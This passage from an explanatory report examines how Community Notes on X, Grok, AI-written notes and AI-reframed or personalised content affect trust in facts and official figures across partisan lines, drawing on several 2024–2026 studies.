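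Suppose the overall mean is 0.3 and all raters are equally lenient, so the leniency term is zero. Suppose also that left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters have +1. Two notes each get 1,000 ratings, 900 from left-leaning raters.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who call it helpful | 100% | 80% |
| Right-leaning raters who call it helpful | 10% | 70% |
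| All raters who call it helpful | 91% | 79% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1.0 on the left and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.1 on the right, which matches the ratings. An early version of Birdwatch required 84% of a note's ratings to be favourable, so it would have shown A and hidden B, while the bridging model does the reverse. Another thousand favourable ratings from the left wouldn't help A, because the viewpoint term already accounts for them.

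In this example, a note reaches 0.4 only if the average of the two sides' ratings is at least 0.7, so a note with unanimous support on the left still needs approval from at least 40% of the right. The real calculation also pulls every estimate towards zero, which makes it hard for notes with few ratings to qualify. X has revised the details over time.

### When the two sides can't agree

The model measures agreement rather than accuracy, though the two often go together. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines found 97% were entirely accurate. Wojcik and colleagues tested notes on representative samples of Twitter users and found that the notes the model selected made people less likely to agree with misleading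 claims, by about as much as journalists' fact-checks do.

DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traces a June 2026 rumour that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before Pratt's, and someone took a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his two main rivals.

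Contributors wrote 60 notes on 29 posts that together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results page. None of them had appeared by 10 June, when DiResta downloaded the data. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but no consensus among raters.

DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can block a basic fact-check. That is the most likely explanation, although raters can also reject an accurate note for being badly written or unnecessary. Either way, contributors cited the official count, but the rule kept it from the people reading the rumour.

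X attaches only about 10% of Community Notes to posts (*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, 2025). The notes people see may therefore earn trust partly because they avoid the hardest subjects. ISD warns that confidence in the programme could fall if X applied notes to controversial posts more often.

Some of the agreement may also be less independent than it looks. Since September 2022, contributors have had to build a record of agreeing with final outcomes before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after that change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Long-standing raters shifted more than newcomers, which suggests that some people learned to match their ratings to the outcome they expected.

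Community Notes also can't confirm that a post is true, because X doesn't display notes that say a post is accurate. This limit matters more for official records, since someone who doubts a genuine jobs figure needs that kind of confirmation. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Contributors had written 2,981 notes saying that posts in the sample were accurate, but X could show none of them.

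A chatbot's developer could avoid the veto by using bridging only to choose the explanation that goes with the official count. The chatbot would always give the count, and ratings from both sides would decide which accurate explanation to include.

### Do people trust notes more than fact-checkers' labels?

Explaining why a post is misleading seems to win more trust across parties than just flagging it. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024), Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs showed 1,810 Americans 36 social media posts, some of them misleading. Depending on the group, the misleading posts carried an expert flag without an explanation, a community flag without an explanation, or a written note saying why the post was misleading. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes significantly more than the flags. The researchers attribute this mainly to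 the explanation rather than to greater trust in community fact-checkers.

In Hegemann's experiment with Republicans, labels credited to other users did only slightly better than fact-checkers' labels, and the difference was uncertain. This counts against the idea that distrustful readers will accept a correction if it comes from ordinary users instead of an institution.

Notes also depend on institutions for their evidence. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites an earlier count of the links in notes, in which 55% went to news sites, 18% to research and only 1.2% to fact-checkers. But Miller and colleagues describe research in which notes on already documented falsehoods were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) found that raters prefer notes with unbiased sources.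 Meta replaced its American fact-checking programme with community notes in 2025, but the volunteers who write them still need somebody to do the original reporting.

### Community Notes after Grok

Grok was probably only part of the reason the number of notes halved in early 2025. NBC News counted nearly 120,000 notes in January and fewer than 60,000 in May. Grok can't have started the decline, which began in February, because users could not tag it in a reply until 7 March. Zhou and Hou may still be right that participation fell further than projected after Grok's launch. Indicator (2026) reports that Renault and colleagues also suspect Grok is replacing notes, though they say their data can't establish the cause.

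In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analyzed 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and reached a different conclusion. Posts that attracted more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a helpful note, so they think the two systems complement each other. However, they compared posts with one another, which would miss a general loss of volunteers across the site.

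Grok typically answered within three minutes of a question, whereas the first helpful note typically came 21 hours after the post. But the median Grok reply had only 44 views, while a note appears beneath the post for everyone. Grok's answers also often give users no record to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, and 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

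X has since rebuilt the supply of notes by letting AI programs propose them, though human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes has risen by 86% since this began in September 2025. In June 2026, their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed.

An independent test suggests that AI-written notes can appeal to both sides, though not equally. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer that published 1,614 notes on X over three months, and compared the notes' ratings with those of 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. X labels these notes as AI-written, so if the machine heuristic led conservatives who distrust human fact-checkers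 to trust AI notes more, we would expect a larger gain on the right.

Raters tended to describe the AI notes as more neutrally worded and better sourced, which may explain their advantage better than the label does. Quality still varies between AI writers. Columbia Journalism Review found several inaccurate notes, including one in which a bot apparently treated Donald Trump's presidency as having ended in January 2021.

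### Messengers from the reader's own party

A fact may be more convincing when it comes from someone who would rather it were false. If a Republican official says that a Republican lost fairly, a Republican voter can't easily dismiss the statement as partisan. In the earlier worked example, a concession from a hostile source raised a reader's belief from 40% to 89%. A friendly source speaking against its own interest should raise belief at least as much, because the reader has even less reason to suspect a trick.

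In the original experiments, the political scientist Adam Berinsky tested corrections of the false rumour that Barack Obama's health-care law would create "death panels" to decide who received treatment. A correction from a Republican politician, who had an interest in letting the rumour spread, persuaded both Republicans and Democrats.

The later experiments on corrections and election messages, described above, give the idea less support. They suggest that a friendly messenger can help but isn't essential.

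The notes on the Los Angeles rumour didn't reach consensus even though Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's top federal prosecutor in the city, reviewed the county's records and said that every candidate had received votes in every update. This doesn't show whether the messenger matters, because it is unclear how many raters saw his statement before they rated the notes.

A practical problem is finding statements to quote, since a chatbot can only use ones that people have really made. An official figure comes out every month, but a politician may never volunteer that an inconvenient one is true. If the chatbot shows Republicans only Republican officials and Democrats only Democratic ones, it also has to guess each user's party. It could instead show everyone an official from each party who accepts the same record, when two such officials exist.

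### Showing the method instead of the name

An answer can also put the evidence first and the agency second. Compare two ways of reporting the same figure:

> According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment was 4.0% in November.

> Interviewers asked people in about 60,000 households about their work. Of those who had a job or were available and looking for one, an estimated 4.0% were unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the result.

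The second version gives a reason to think the figure would be hard to manipulate, whereas the first relies on the reader's trust in a name. A skeptical reader who finds that reason convincing will expect the bureau to affirm fewer false claims, and so will learn more from the figure.

Survey results are consistent with this. AP-NORC found that far more people accept information because it is based on data than because a federal agency has verified it. The experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues is stronger evidence because it measured reactions to actual corrections, and it found that the explanation mattered more than who gave it. But the notes it tested explained why a post was misleading, not how an agency produced a number. Readers may accept "this photo is from 2019" more readily than an account of survey sampling.

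The San Francisco videos about election safeguards showed that more detail isn't always better. Explanations also do little to persuade people who think the underlying data are fake. In Los Angeles, the county's figures were public and independent trackers had logged each update, but the notes that cited them still failed.

Describing the method can't fully replace naming the bureau either. An answer that hides the bureau's role to avoid annoying Democrats would be misleading and no longer anchored to an official record, and the reader would have no way to check the figure. Developers can change the order and emphasis, but they still have to name the source.

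### Rewriting loaded language

Word choice may put readers off before they reach the evidence. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested whether AI could fix this. The study used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite ten opinion headlines and their short descriptions from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. These were the ten that conservatives in a pilot study had trusted least.

The first experiment changed only emotive words. One headline called Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act a "license" to discriminate, and the rewrite replaced those words with "criticism" and "permission". Each of 176 Republicans read a random mix of original and rewritten headlines. The rewrites had no detectable effect on trust, on whether the headline seemed to tell the whole story, or on willingness to consider its perspective. Readers didn't see the rewrites as less biased, either. Another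 group of conservatives noticed a small difference when they saw both versions side by side, but news readers normally see only one.

In the second experiment, the model could restructure sentences and change the framing. The new version described Trump's order as "viewed as permitting discrimination" instead of asserting that it licensed discrimination. The participants were 176 conservatives and 172 liberals.

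| Change after reframing | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the headline (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.37 | +0.16 |
| Perceived bias against the reader's side (scale of 0 to 6) | −0.34 | +0.03 (not significant) |

Both liberals and conservatives trusted the reframed headlines more, so the feared backlash from liberals didn't happen. The gains were largest among people with little trust in the media, which is encouraging because they are the hardest readers to reach. But the pilot ratings ranged from about 3.4 to 4.0 out of 7, so a gain of 0.37 probably moved conservatives only from mild distrust to roughly neutral.

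The reframing may have worked partly by weakening the claims. "Critics view this as discrimination" is easier to accept than "this is discrimination", because it can be true even if the critics are wrong. When conservatives compared the two versions, they said a factual claim had been added, removed or changed in 38% of cases, compared with 24% for the word swaps. The model was also instructed to use "a conservative communication style", so the text was adapted to one side rather than strictly neutral.

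This technique suits the interpretation around an official figure better than the figure itself. "Unemployment is viewed as being 4.0%" would present a measurement as an opinion. But a chatbot could replace "the job market remains strong" with a sentence saying that some economists called the report strong while others pointed to people leaving the labour force. That would make the answer more accurate and less partisan. Simply instructing a model to be neutral also reduced perceived slant in the study by Westwood and his coauthors.

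Developers should test such changes on people. Feroz and Kunst had six AI models simulate the participants, and all six wrongly predicted that the word swaps would increase trust. Three also predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. A company that relied on these predictions would have adopted the ineffective word swaps and might have rejected an edit that works.

### Different sources for different readers

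The most ambitious alternative is to give each person the evidence in a form they already like. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,265 Americans around the 2024 election. Participants rated true and false statements about immigration, inflation, fuel and overpopulation on a five-point scale. One group then saw responses from three other people, while the other saw responses from two other people and a bot. Both groups could then change their ratings.

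A program separate from the bot first predicted which news sources and style of argument the participant would prefer. The bot then searched more than 70,000 articles from ten left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, summarised what it found, and rewrote the summary in the predicted style. The researchers had already told the bot whether each statement was true, so it did not have to determine this itself.

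People with a bot moved 0.35 points closer to the truth on average, compared with 0.10 for people without one. When participants could choose whom to follow in later rounds, 70.2% chose the bot at least once. They also tended to follow people with more accurate beliefs. The effect was similar across demographic groups and among people who were sceptical of the media.

These results show that an accurate bot helps, but they don't show that personalising it does, because everyone who had a bot had a personalised one. The comparison group saw another person's opinion instead. A bot that gave everyone the same accurate summary might have done just as well. Some other evidence suggests that tailoring adds little. Feroz and Kunst cite an experiment in which fitting AI-written political messages to each reader increased persuasion by less than one percentage point, but Proma and colleagues cite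 studies in which personalised messages worked better than general ones.

Personalisation more clearly weakens a common record, because two people may never learn that their favourite outlets took the same number from the same agency. Chatbots that remember a user's party have the same problem. The system also has to guess people's politics, and Proma and colleagues warn that someone could use a similar bot to spread falsehoods.

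Their data suggest a way to avoid this trade-off. Participants moved further towards the truth when the bot's reply mixed cues from sources with different leanings. The researchers didn't assign that mixture at random, so it may not have caused the larger shift. If it did, a chatbot could show everyone the same official figure, followed by the same left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that accept it, without knowing anyone's party.
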